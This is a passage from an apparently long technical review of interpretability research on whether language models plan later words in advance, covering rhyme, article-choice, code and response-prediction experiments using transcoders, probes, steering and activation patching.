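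Hanna and Ameisen search such circuits for features that stand for a word the model has not yet written. They then set those features to zero or multiply them, and observe how the output changes. The edge values are exact only when the model's attention patterns are held fixed, so a circuit does not explain why a position attended where it did. Transcoders also take a lot of compute to train. According to *What's the plan?*, a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to every later layer, takes days to train on a high-end processor even for a modestly sized model.

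### What a decoded word shows

Early work tested only whether a model's activations contained information about later words. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to recover the tokens that GPT-J-6B, a 28-layer model, would produce after the next one, using single activations. They trained linear models to predict these tokens. They also transplanted an activation into an unrelated prompt, such as one asking to hear more about something, to see whether the model would continue with the original text. Their most successful version replaced the unrelated prompt with ten vectors trained to draw out the information.

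This version recovered later tokens with more than 48% accuracy, with the best results in the middle layers. A baseline that guesses each token from the one before it reached 20.1%, so the activation held information about more than the next token. But the sample included only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. Decoding also worked best where the continuation was most predictable. Accuracy for the token after the next one was 26% where the model's confidence in the next token was below 30%, and 95% where it was above 90%. Pal and colleagues did not call what they found planning.

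Hanna and Ameisen explain the problem using a model that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. After the model prints 6, the number *k* places later will be 6 + 2*k*, so a linear probe can use an activation that encodes 6 to correctly predict 14, four places ahead. The model may not have computed 14, because the probe can do the addition.

Patching alone would not reveal that a predictable continuation had been mistaken for a plan. If a model were counting by twos and a researcher replaced the activation for 6 with one for 20, the model would presumably continue 22, 24, 26, 28. The number four places ahead would change, although the patch altered only the current number. Evidence of planning therefore has to show both that the activation represents the later word and that changing it has an effect.

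### Definitions that add a cause

Hanna and Ameisen count a representation as planning only if it causes a word at least two tokens ahead (forward planning) and also shapes the words before that one (backward planning). Their example of why both parts matter is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent "Austin" while it processes "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later, which would be forward planning. But "is" follows "Texas" whatever the capital is called, so the model can predict it without knowing the answer, and there is no backward planning. A model should continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", where the article depends on the noun. If removing the representation of "accountant" makes "an" less likely, the model was using the later word to choose the earlier one.

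Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turn these ideas into conditions that a program can check. Their features come from sparse autoencoders, which break an activation into features much as a transcoder does. Let *f* be a feature at layer ℓ and an earlier position *t*, let *y*ₙ be the token the model is about to predict, and let *y*ₘ be a later one. The feature counts as planning for *y*ₘ if it meets both of these conditions:

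```
Future-token encoding:  y_m is among the K tokens that f's direction promotes most

Precursor influence:    subtracting α · (f's direction) at layer ℓ, position t,
                        and regenerating the text
                          (i)   changes the next token y_n
                          (ii)  changes at least one token between y_n and y_m
                          (iii) removes y_m from the text
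```

In the counting example, a feature for 6 would fail the encoding condition unless it also promoted 14. The Texas example fails part (i), because "is" stays the same. If a feature encodes a later word but affects it only just before the model writes it, that counts as improvisation. Nainani and colleagues answer "can't say" in two cases, which they leave out of their counts. Either the later word already appears in the prompt, so the model may be attending to it there, or the intervention produces nonsense.

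Gemma 2 2B, the model they studied, has 26 layers with about 16,000 features each, so 100 tokens give roughly 42 million combinations of feature and token to test. Their program first keeps the 20,000 to 30,000 that best account for the next token. It then groups those that promote the same later token and steers each group together. The program has to run again at each token because a plan that leaves the next word unchanged can be detected only at a later word.

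Part (ii) is a weak condition because it requires only some change. A model's output becomes part of its input, so a different next token will often alter what follows, and the later word may disappear only because the text has taken a different direction. The conditions do not require the original words to have been leading up to that word, whereas *What's the plan?* defines successful planning so that the words in between must make the goal more likely.

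*What's the plan?* tests whether a model planned a rhyme by having it regenerate the last word of a line. For example, a model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick" to rhyme with "brick". The researchers remove the first line of the couplet and the word "trick", then have the model supply a new last word. If the model had composed the line without regard to the rhyme, the remaining words should suit other rhymes just as well. If the new last words rhyme with "brick" more often than chance, the rest of the line was helping to lead to that rhyme. The researchers repeat the test on lines written under steering towards another rhyme.

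Hanna and Ameisen make a related comparison for couplets. They steer a model towards a new rhyme and give it two unfinished lines, one written under steering and one written without it. If the model plans backwards from the rhyme, it should reach the new rhyme more often from the line written under steering.

| Definition | What represents the later word | Effect on the later word | Effect on the words before it |
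|---|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | A feature that promotes the word | Subtracting the feature removes it | The next word and at least one other word change |
| *What's the plan?* | Activations that encode a property of the word, such as its rhyme | Steering produces a word with the new property | They make the goal more likely |
| Hanna and Ameisen | A representation of the specific word or concept | The representation causes it, two or more tokens ahead | They form a context that the word fits |

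These differences can change whether a case counts as planning. Read literally, Nainani and colleagues' conditions exclude "an accountant" if "accountant" is one token, because no token lies between it and "an". Hanna and Ameisen treat the same phrase as their simplest example of planning. A model that represents only a rhyme, and no particular word, could meet the definition in *What's the plan?* but fail a test that looks for the word. For an overseer, a definition that covers properties such as rhyme or gist is probably more useful, since a model could settle on the gist of a harmful answer before it settles on any of the words.

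### When steering changes the input instead of the plan

An intervention can change a model's output as expected even if the model had no plan. In one experiment in *Where's the Plan?*, the first line of a couplet ended in "fright". The researchers replaced the activation at that word with one from a run where the line ended in "fear", and the model finished the couplet with "appear". The patch may have changed a plan for the second line. A simpler explanation is that it had the same effect as changing "fright" to "fear" in the prompt, and the model selected a rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line.

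The simpler explanation is especially plausible in early layers, where an activation still largely reflects the word at its own position. The "fear" patch was at layer 1, and another successful patch was at layer 0. *What's the plan?* reports that all 23 models could be steered at the last word of the first line, typically in the lower layers. These results show that the models store something about the word and use it later, but not when the models choose a rhyme.

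The line break after the rhyme word is a better place to intervene. It is the same token in both runs, so any difference there must come from what the model computed about the earlier text. Of the 14 models in *Where's the Plan?*, only Gemma 3 27B relied on the line break, while the others kept using the rhyme word itself. Even an effect at the line break can be ambiguous, because the activation there may encode either the "-ight" ending of the last line or a plan to end the next line with "night". Both would affect the final word, so researchers also need to check whether the words before it change to suit the new ending.

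Steering can also mislead by forcing the next word. Jacopin injected features for words such as "around" at the line break before Gemma 2 2B wrote a line. With one transcoder, the injected word opened the line in 703 of 720 samples, and the effect did not last until the rhyme. Among lines that did not contain the injected word, none ended in the target rhyme with steering, compared with 20 without it. Across all lines, 38 ended in the target rhyme with steering and 21 without it, but some of the 38 ended in the injected word itself.

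In a related check, Jacopin injected randomly chosen features at every position in a prompt. Their effect on the words they promote was greatest at the final token in all ten trials on Gemma, nine of ten on Llama and six of ten on Qwen. The other trials showed no clear effect. Steering may therefore work best at a particular position only because that position is closest to the output.

Subtracting an inactive feature removes nothing from the model's computation and only pushes it in the opposite direction. In all seven of Jacopin's combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, the features were inactive at the last prompt token, so "suppressing" them there could not have removed a plan. Results also depend heavily on which feature is chosen. In one small model, switching to a different feature changed the increase in the target word's probability from 3.5 times to 33,860 times. Even then,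 the probability was only 0.009 because it had started near zero. Jacopin recommends reporting the probability itself along with the ratio.

### What next-token training rewards

Developers pretrain a language model by teacher forcing. The model learns to predict each token of a real text from the true tokens before it, even if it would have written different ones. An error at a later token also adjusts the computation at earlier positions, because attention connects them. Training can therefore favor computing information before it is needed.

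*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) proposes two explanations for why activations predict later words. Under "pre-caching", the model computes information that will help it later, even though this doesn't help predict the next token and may make that prediction worse. Under "breadcrumbs", the features that are best for predicting the next token also happen to help with later ones.

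"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" tests whether a model prepares information specifically for later tokens, called pre-caching, or only reuses what it computed to predict the current one. It compares ordinary models with "myopic" ones, whose training doesn't use the error at one token to adjust the computation at earlier positions. A myopic model can still read its earlier activations, but training never rewards it for preparing them for later use. The difference in loss between myopic and ordinary training, called the myopia gap, measures how much pre-caching helps.

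They first built a task that requires preparation. At each step, a small transformer receives a random number *x*ₙ and a switch *z*ₙ that is either 0 or 1, and has to output

```
y_n = z_n · [ sin(10 x_(n−1)) + ... + sin(10 x_(n−10)) ] + (1 − z_n) · x_n
```

The efficient method is to compute the sine of each number when it arrives, even though the current answer doesn't use that sine. Otherwise the model has to compute ten sines at once. With the switch on 30% of the time, the ordinary model had a scaled loss of 0.003 and the myopic one 1.03, while always answering zero would have scored 1.26. Probes detected the sine of the current number in the ordinary model after its first layer. Transformers can therefore learn to prepare for later positions when the task requires it.

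Predicting ordinary language required much less advance computation for later tokens. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not read earlier positions reached 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of context. Wu and colleagues concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what small models do.

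Among Pythia models of 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap grew with size from the 70-million-parameter model upwards. This is weaker evidence than the GPT-2 comparison, because the experiment only fine-tuned Pythia models that had already had ordinary training. All the language experiments also used sequences of 64 tokens, which are too short to reveal preparation for a later paragraph. Pre-caching is also broader than planning, since the stored information need not concern any particular later word.

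Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, argue that teacher forcing can prevent a model from learning to look ahead. Their test uses a graph with several arms leading out from a central start node, and the goal is at the end of one arm. The model receives a shuffled list of the connections and the names of the start and goal nodes, and has to write out the path from start to goal. The only hard choice is the first step. A model could find that step by tracing the path back from the goal, since each node on the way has only one predecessor.

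Under teacher forcing, the model sees the correct earlier nodes during training, so it can find every node after the first by an easier method, which is to follow the one connection that leads outwards from the previous node. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this a "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. Once the model has learned the cheat, predicting the later nodes no longer teaches it anything about tracing back from the goal.

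The first node alone gives the model very little to learn from. Suppose that tracing back takes *l* operations and the model has to find each among *C* candidates. One wrong operation makes the answer wrong, so in the worst case training has to search *C*^*l* combinations, or 100,000 with ten candidates and five operations.

The experiments matched this account. Transformers and Mamba models, which use a different architecture, learned up to 200,000 training graphs perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they did no better than picking an arm at random, which gives 20% accuracy with five arms. When the researchers supplied a random first node, most models followed that arm to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal. Training on the path in reverse, from goal to start, greatly improved accuracy. So did hiding the correct answer during training and requiring the model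 to predict the whole path at once, but only on some of the easier graphs.

Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that stories could suffer in the same way. An author may need to invent a backstory before writing the conflict that the backstory later resolves. A model that always sees the true conflict and backstory in training could learn to write a plausible resolution without learning how to set one up. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) adds that the problem gets worse when the model generates text, because it must then continue from its own early mistakes, which it never had to do in training.

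The graph task is an extreme case, since almost nothing except looking ahead helps with the first node. In ordinary text, anticipating a later word sometimes helps predict the next token. A model that anticipates "accountant" will predict "an" more accurately, and Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3 14B does this. They argue that the benefit is small. If the model wrongly expects "a", teacher forcing supplies "an" anyway, so the mistake does not make the noun harder to predict.

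Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models trained with on-policy reinforcement learning may face more pressure to plan, but they did not test the idea. In this kind of training, the model writes its own text and receives a score for the result, so a poor early word can spoil everything after it. *What's the plan?* found higher planning scores in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions. This fits the suggestion, but instruction tuning often combines several training methods, so the comparison does not isolate reinforcement learning. If Hanna and Ameisen are right, experiments on models trained only to predict the next token will underestimate how much planning occurs in models that have had extensive reinforcement learning.

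## Choosing a later word in advance

Some words in a text have to suit a word that comes later. A writer who puts "an" before a noun has usually chosen the noun already, and a poet who wants a natural rhyme has to write the line to lead up to it. Researchers have used couplets, articles and short programs to test whether language models also choose later words in advance, and their conclusions conflict. *What's the plan?* tested 23 models and calls implicit planning universal, from 1 billion parameters upwards. Hanna and Ameisen concluded that even a model with 14 billion parameters rarely plans several tokens ahead. Nainani and colleagues found no plan when a model with 2 billion parameters wrote a couplet.

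These experiments used different models, but much of the conflict between their results comes from differences in method. The researchers intervened at different places in the text, some looked for a planned sound and others for a specific word, and they set different standards for how far the words in between had to lead up to the planned sound or word.

### "Rabbit" at the line break

The dispute goes back to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked it to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

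The researchers traced the circuit behind "rabbit" with a cross-layer transcoder of 30 million features, and found that important parts of the circuit were active much earlier, at the line break before the second line. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then raised the probability of that word at the end of the line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, writing the line without regard to its ending and then, at the last word, picking something that rhymed with "grab it" and fitted the carrot.

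A transcoder only approximates the model, so this circuit was a hypothesis. To test it on Haiku itself, the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and injected a feature for "green" that they had found in a different poem. This changed the final word when they did it at the line break, but had no effect at other tokens of the prompt.

The plan also shaped the words before the rhyme. The researchers traced the circuit for "like", in the middle of the line, and found that the same "rabbit" features promoted a group of comparison features, which respond just before phrases such as "like a". When they suppressed "rabbit", the model dropped the comparison and described the hunger as "a powerful habit".

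In a broader test, Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", and without injection Haiku ended the second line in "night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", it wrote about lighting the path of "a lone white rabbit". Neither line rhymes with the first, but both are worded to fit the new ending. Some results were clumsier, such as a line about a bot "who tried to be helpful and green". In another poem, injecting "rabbit" produced a line ending in "hare", so the feature may represent the animal as much as the word.

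This experiment is the best evidence that a language model can choose a specific word several tokens ahead and write towards it, but it does not show how often that happens. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed some or because Haiku does not always plan. They describe their case studies as existence proofs, chosen from the roughly one prompt in four for which their method gives a satisfying explanation. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment because Haiku's weights are private. Jacopin also notes that the researchers did not report how strongly they steered.

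Later researchers studied open models, whose weights anyone can download. Their experiments are only partly comparable with the Haiku study or with one another.

| Study | Models | Planned item | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | A specific word | Features at the line break and other prompt tokens |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | A specific token | Features at any earlier position |
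| *What's the plan?* | 23 models, 1B to 32B | A rhyme sound, or the noun that answers a question | An average difference added at one token |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | A noun or number, or a rhyme sound | Features just before the article or verb, or at the end of the first line |
| *Where's the Plan?* | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | A rhyme sound | The whole activation at the rhyme word or line break |
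| Jacopin | Four models, 0.6B to 2.6B | A rhyme word or sound | Features at each prompt token, or the whole activation at the line break |

### Small words that depend on later ones

The shortest possible plan covers a single word. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen3 models 458 descriptions of professions and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is", and recorded whether the models continued with "a" or "an". The right article was "a" in 353 cases and "an" in 105. Models of every size got more than 80% of the "a" cases right, but the two smallest did so by always writing "a". Accuracy on the "an" cases was higher in the 4B and 8B models and first passed 80% in the 14B model.

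In the 14B model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is", and they fed other features that promote "an". When the model had chosen the article correctly, the researchers set the noun's features to zero, and "an" became less likely. When it had failed, they multiplied those features by five, and "an" became much more likely. Multiplying the noun's features also worked on the 4B and 8B models, which seem to have the same mechanism but often fail to activate it. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help.

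Neither intervention made much difference when the right answer was "a". This makes sense if the model defaults to "a" and needs information about the noun only to override that default.

Hanna and Ameisen tested two explanations that don't involve planning. First, the vector for "accountant" might resemble the one for "an", so that boosting the noun also boosts the article. When they repeated the interventions with all other features frozen, which leaves only this direct route, the effects shrank sharply. Second, the model might treat "an accountant" as one long word. To test this, they used sentences in which a verb depends on a number, such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", where the model should write "is 1". A model is much less likely to store "is 1 dog left" as a single unit.

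Models with at least 8B parameters correctly chose "is". Smaller models wrote "there are 1 dog", though they gave the right number whichever verb the researchers supplied. They could do the subtraction but did not use the result in time to choose the verb.

The same approach worked less well in Spanish, where the article depends on the gender of the noun. No Qwen3 model chose "la" correctly more than 60% of the time, and few features for the coming noun were active. The approach worked better in Chinese, which puts a measure word between a number and a noun, roughly like "head" in "four head of cattle." Hanna and Ameisen took ten sentences and replaced the features for the expected noun with those from another sentence. The measure word changed to match the new noun in 20% to 52% of cases, generally more often in larger models.

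*What's the plan?* reports that steering affects the choice between "a" and "an" in all 23 models it studied, including those with 1 billion parameters. The researchers paired nouns that take different articles, such as "eye" and "heart", and had another language model, Claude Opus 4.1, write questions that suggest one or the other. When they steered a model towards "heart" on a question about an eye, the answers contained "heart" more often, and "a" replaced "an".

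This result is compatible with the failures of the small Qwen3 models, because it measures a shift in the proportion of articles rather than accuracy. The task was also easier, since the researchers kept only questions that at least two of three small models could answer, and each prompt opened with two worked examples, one containing "a" and one containing "an". A small model may well adjust its article when the noun is obvious but still default to "a" when the noun is harder to find.

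The steering could also have acted on the article directly, since each vector separates a noun that takes "an" from one that takes "a". A small experiment with Gemma 3 27B addressed a similar doubt about verbs. The prompt said that 4 of 7 keys were lost and asked the model to continue from "Now there". It normally wrote "are 3". When the researchers steered it towards questions whose answer is 1, it wrote "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When they instead added "is" to the prompt, it never wrote "1". So in this example, steering changed the answer the model was going to give as well as the verb. But the example was favourable, and across the test questions steering produced the new number in at most 9% of cases.

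### Where a model keeps the rhyme

A couplet requires the model to look further ahead. In *Where's the Plan?*, the rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break on average. The researchers trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyme word from activations at different positions. If a model prepares the rhyme at the line break, a probe there should do better than one at the first word of the new line, even though that word is closer to the rhyme. In Gemma 3, the line-break probe's advantage grew from 11 percentage points in the 1B model to 38 in the 27B model. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, it had no clear advantage in models up to 8B, but it did in the largest models, at 32B and 70B.

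Most of the models that held this information at the line break did not use it there. When the researchers patched in activations from a poem with a different rhyme, at every layer at once, the model's line took the new rhyme this often:

| Model | Replaced at the rhyme word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
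| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Patching one layer at a time showed how information about the rhyme moves through Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. The patch worked at the rhyme word in the early layers and stopped working there at around layer 30. At about the same depth, it began to work at the line break, where its success rate peaked at 63% at layer 33. This estimate is rough because it comes from five pairs of prompts, whose rates ranged from 40% to 90%. A steering experiment with much more data showed the same pattern with a higher success rate, 85% to 95% between layers 30 and 40.

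The researchers then looked for the parts of the model that carry the rhyme from the rhyme word to the line break. Each layer has several attention heads, each with its own weighting of the earlier positions. At the line break, three heads in layers 28 and 30 placed at least 95% of their weight on the rhyme word. Replacing the output of those three had almost no effect, but replacing the output of the top five produced the new rhyme 46% of the time. In a stricter test, changing only what these five heads copied from the rhyme word produced it 57% of the time, about nine-tenths of the effect of replacing the whole activation. Replacing random sets of heads had no effect. Five heads therefore do most of the copying in this model, at least for the five pairs of prompts tested.

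*What's the plan?* examined how a model retrieves the planned rhyme. The researchers could steer Gemma 2 9B at the line break, as they could Gemma 3 27B. In Gemma 2 9B, they found two attention heads, in layers 30 and 31, that attend to the rhyme word and the line break throughout the second line. These heads influence the output only at certain points, usually late in the line. For example, after a first line ending in "brick", the model would normally continue "And stood for years, enduring" with "every trick", but steering towards a different rhyme made "sun and rain" more likely than "every trick". The researchers then removed the steering and gave only these two heads the activations they would have had with steering. Across four cases, this recovered between 59% and 93% of the steering's effect on the next token.

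Even a model that uses the line break may not need it. *What's the plan?* blocked Gemma 3 27B's attention to the rhyme word, the line break, or both. The model could no longer complete the couplets well when both were blocked. When only one was blocked, it still rhymed, although its lines led up to the rhyme slightly less well. The patching results suggest that when the two positions carry different rhymes, the model usually follows the one at the line break.

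Jacopin found no sign of a plan at the line break in smaller models. Jacopin patched the entire activation there, at every layer, using poems that differed only in their rhyme. With the patch, 11 of 1,260 lines used the new rhyme, compared with 4 without it. Jacopin interprets this as limiting where the Haiku result applies, not refuting it.

Size alone does not explain which models use the line break, since Gemma 2 9B does and Llama 3.1 70B does not. Tokenisation does not explain it either. Qwen and Llama merge the comma and the line break into one token while Gemma keeps them separate, but the smaller Gemma 3 models do not use the line break even though they share the tokenisation of the 27B model, which does.

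A model that doesn't use information stored at the line break may still plan. The first line's rhyme word already fixes the sound, so the model can look it up there and doesn't need a second copy at the line break. The patching experiments can't show whether the model chooses the earlier words of the second line to lead up to the rhyme, because they counted only final words. Some prompts also supplied the opening of that line, such as "and hoped that".

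### Whether the line leads up to the rhyme

Two of the studies appear to contradict each other directly on this question. *What's the plan?* used its regeneration test, in which a model sees only the second line, without its last word, and supplies a new last word. In all 23 models, the new word had the original rhyme more often than chance. The researchers then steered the models towards a different rhyme and repeated the test. The new words matched that rhyme about as often as they had matched the original rhyme without steering. In one example, steering changed Gemma 2 9B's line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to one that ended "bathed in golden light". A reader who saw only "bathed in golden" would probably guess "light" too.

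The subject of the lines might make a rhyme likely without any planning. A first line about light could lead to a second line about the sky, for which "night" would be a natural last word. The steered lines make this explanation less likely, because their first lines came from a different rhyme family. It remains possible, though, because a vector averaged over lines ending in "light", "night" and "bright" could carry some of the meaning these words share.

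Hanna and Ameisen ran their test on 985 first lines covering 43 topics. Qwen3 14B rhymed correctly about 60% of the time without steering. At the end of the first line, they then weakened the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for another. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, or up to 60% if a matching vowel counted. In these models, steering also changed the middle of the second line more than random sampling did. But the changed words did not help the models rhyme, since with the steering still on, each model reached the new rhyme equally often from its steered line and from its original one.

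Both studies included Qwen3 models, so the choice of model cannot fully explain the different results. The results can both be correct, because the tests measure different things. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept steering it, so the model could still get the new rhyme from it at the last moment. A modest contribution from the words in between would then be hard to detect. *What's the plan?* removed the first line, so only the words of the second line could indicate the rhyme. This regeneration test can therefore detect a weak contribution from those words, while Hanna and Ameisen's test shows that Qwen3 hardly needs it.

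The circuits in the larger Qwen3 models suggest why the lead-up is weak. The models show little sign of a plan at the start of the second line. Near its end, features that respond to an approaching line ending direct attention back to the end of the first line, which lets the model retrieve the rhyme. When Hanna and Ameisen switched these features on early, most models rhymed more than two tokens too soon, and sometimes kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When they suppressed the features on couplets the models had previously rhymed, all but the smallest model rhymed less than 20% of the time. The two heads in Gemma 2 9B also have most of their effect late in the line. A model that retrieves the rhyme with a few words to go can still prepare a suitable final phrase, which might be enough to pass the regeneration test.

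In a small minority of couplets, Qwen3 14B had features for a specific rhyme word before the phrase that contained it, such as a "night" feature before "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen injected such features into the openings of children's stories. With a "night" feature, a girl who had seen a cat and started to follow it instead "saw a cat in the night". A "dream" feature led to "a recurring dream". Even in the 14B model, only 10% of the outputs contained the word, stayed coherent and adapted the words before it.

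Nainani and colleagues gave the carrot line to the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, which answered "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Their program found no features that met its conditions for planning at any point in the line. Features for sounds such as "et" combined with features for compulsion, which respond to phrases like "had to grab", to produce "habit". The features that promote the word itself had an effect only at the last token. This looks like the improvisation that Lindsey and colleagues had expected from Haiku, but the result comes from one couplet, and the program would not have counted a plan for the sound alone.

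### A sound or a particular word

The distinction between a sound and a word matters because the first line supplies the sound. If that line ends in "tight", the next should end in "-ight", but the model still has to choose between words such as "light" and "night". Only that kind of choice resembles Haiku's choice of "rabbit".

*What's the plan?* tested this choice in its two models that use the line break. The researchers collected first lines that led strongly to "night" and others that led strongly to "light", and computed a vector from the average difference between the two groups. They added this vector at the line break after "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight". Both words rhyme with "tight", so planning only the sound would not determine which one the model chose. Steering changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percent in Gemma 2 9B and 50 percent in Gemma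 3 27B, a smaller effect than steering between rhyme sounds. Only a handful of first lines were suggestive enough to use, so the vector may have been poor. The researchers suggest that planning for a specific word may appear only in larger models, perhaps including Haiku.

The claim "universal from 1 billion parameters" therefore applies only to sounds and to nouns that a question makes obvious. This information is available inside the model and influences some of the words leading up to the later one. The claim that models rarely plan far ahead is about the stronger ability to choose a word in advance and arrange a whole line around it. The evidence for that ability comes mainly from the Haiku model, which showed it in about half the poems, while the open models have at most parts of it.

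It is unknown how far this extends to current models. The largest open model in these experiments has 70 billion parameters, and Haiku dates from 2024. Larger Qwen3 models were better than smaller ones at both choosing articles and adapting short phrases, so newer and larger models may plan further ahead than any of those tested, though neither trend shows how much further.

### Planning in code

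Code offers a different test, because a choice early in a line can depend on a symbol that comes much later. Nainani and colleagues took 60 basic Python exercises that the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B had solved. Their program could classify 24 of them, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. They found no rule that predicted an exercise's group, and the model sometimes switched between planning and improvisation within a single exercise.

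One exercise is to write a function that sorts pairs by their second element, which Python numbers as element 1. Just before the model wrote a comma after the name of the list, some of its features already promoted the "1" the code would need several tokens later. When the researchers subtracted these features, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma. The "1" never appeared, and the program failed its test.

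Another asks for the *n*th tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with *n* layers. The model used the formula

```
n(n + 1)(n + 2) / 6
```

Features for the later "2" were active before the model wrote the first bracket. Without these features, the model wrote an incorrect recursive function instead of the formula.

These two cases are weaker evidence of planning than they appear. The program traced the earliest planning feature in both to layer 0, at the word "sorted" in one and at the word "find" in the instructions of the other. Subtracting a feature that early may have changed how the model read the task rather than a plan for its answer. The method also accepts a feature if the later token is among the ten tokens it promotes most, and the researchers found features for which the other nine seemed unrelated to the task. A third example is more convincing because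 the feature, which promoted "sort", appeared at layer 17 and was active at the indentation just before the model began its code.

The base version of the model, before instruction tuning, solved all 11 improvisation exercises but only 7 of 13 planning exercises. On the tetrahedral exercise, it had features for the correct "2" and for a minus sign, which belonged to a wrong formula. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the minus-sign features, the base model wrote the correct formula. They infer that instruction tuning helps a model choose among plans it could already form. This inference is tentative because there were so few exercises, and Hanna and Ameisen's results are mixed. Their base models were slightly better than the tuned ones at choosing "an" but much worse at choosing "is", which they attribute to the emphasis on mathematics in Qwen3's instruction tuning.

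### Choosing words before content

Most of this planning is what the old pipeline called lexicalisation, which means choosing words such as "rabbit" or "accountant". Making the article or verb agree with the chosen word is part of surface realisation. The article and arithmetic tasks involve almost no content determination, because the prompt has already fixed what the answer should convey. They show that a model can choose a word before it writes the grammar around it, as a hand-built system would.

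The couplets reverse the pipeline's order. A data-to-text system would first decide to mention a meadow and then describe it as green. When researchers injected "green" as the line's ending, Haiku came up with a meadow to suit the word. Rhyme encourages this because it makes the form of one word more important than the line's content. Ordinary prose seldom has such a constraint. An overseer who knew that a line would end in "rabbit" would still know very little about the rest of its content.

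The code exercises come closer to a decision about content. A formula and a function that calls itself solve the same problem in different ways, and the choice between them affects all the code that follows. But the feature that seemed to control this choice was the one at layer 0, where the case that the model is planning is weakest.

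## Settling topic, order and length before writing

Content determination settles what a whole text will convey, and document structuring settles the order, whereas choosing a rhyme or a noun in advance settles only one word. If a language model carries out these two stages before it writes, its activations at the end of the prompt, or soon afterwards, should already reflect the choices.

In the weekend forecast example, a convincing result would start with a request for a short forecast that doesn't specify which facts to include. Before the text reaches the subject of wind, a probe would predict whether the forecast will mention it, and would do so more accurately than a program that reads the same table, request and text so far. Changing the activation would add wind to the forecast or remove it, and the rest would still describe the same weekend. For document structuring, a similar change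 would reorder the days without changing the facts.

The comparison with a program that reads only the text matters because the request may already determine most of the response's content. A response to a request for an onion soup recipe will very likely mention onions, so a probe could predict that mention whether or not the model has planned anything.

### Predicting a response from its prompt

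In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes on activations at the end of the prompt to predict six attributes of the response. They used four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and the base version of each. The classification tasks had the same number of examples in each class, so the score from guessing is easy to work out.

| What the probe predicts | The model's task | Score from guessing |
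|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | Answer a general question or instruction | Correlation of 0 |
| Number of reasoning steps | Solve a maths problem in numbered steps | Correlation of 0 |
| Animal in the story | Add a sentence that introduces a new animal | 0.25 |
| Multiple-choice answer | Explain briefly, then choose from five options | 0.20 |
| Whether the answer will be right | Analyse a hard question, then choose an option | 0.50 |
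| Whether the model's stance will match the facts | Discuss a statement, then agree or express doubt | 0.50 |

The probes beat guessing on all six attributes. For length and number of steps, their predictions correlated strongly with the actual values in the chat models and more weakly in the base models. A probe trained on one dataset also worked on another of the same kind, though less accurately for length and steps. Within each model family, probes predicted better on the larger models.

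Dong and colleagues count successful prediction as planning, but several of these results have a simpler explanation. A hard maths problem takes more steps, and a hard question is more likely to get a wrong answer, so a probe that detected difficulty could predict both the number of steps and whether the answer is wrong. Difficulty would also carry over from one dataset to another. In the multiple-choice task, the model may well have worked out its answer before it began the explanation. That would be worth knowing, because the explanation would then come after the decision it appears to support, but the question determines the right answer. The story task is the best test of content determination, since the prompt asks for an animal without saying which.

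Dong and colleagues compared their probes with guessing, not with a program that predicts the animal from the prompt. They always had the model choose its most probable token, so each prompt had only one response. A probe could therefore succeed by learning which kinds of opening lead to which animals. For example, a story set on a farm might tend to get a different animal from one set in a bedroom. The dataset also contained responses cut off several tokens before the word that reveals the animal. If the scores include these examples, they partly reflect text that the model had already written.

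The researchers then applied the probes at evenly spaced points in the response to predict the story animals and whether a medical answer would be right. The probes' accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. The researchers suggest that the model begins with an overall plan, concentrates on local wording, and returns to the plan as the text makes the outcome clearer. However, they reused earlier probes instead of training new ones for each point, so the model may have kept the information mid-response in a form these probes could not read.

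Asking a model about its response worked much less well than probing it. Dong and colleagues asked chat models to estimate the length of an answer before giving it, and the estimates correlated only weakly with the lengths of answers the models had written in a separate run. For base models, which received worked examples, the correlation was close to zero. These were rank correlations, so consistent overestimation would not have lowered them. The comparison favours the probes, which were trained on many labelled responses. Still, an overseer could not have replaced the probes by asking these models for an estimate.

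### Moving an animal from one story to another

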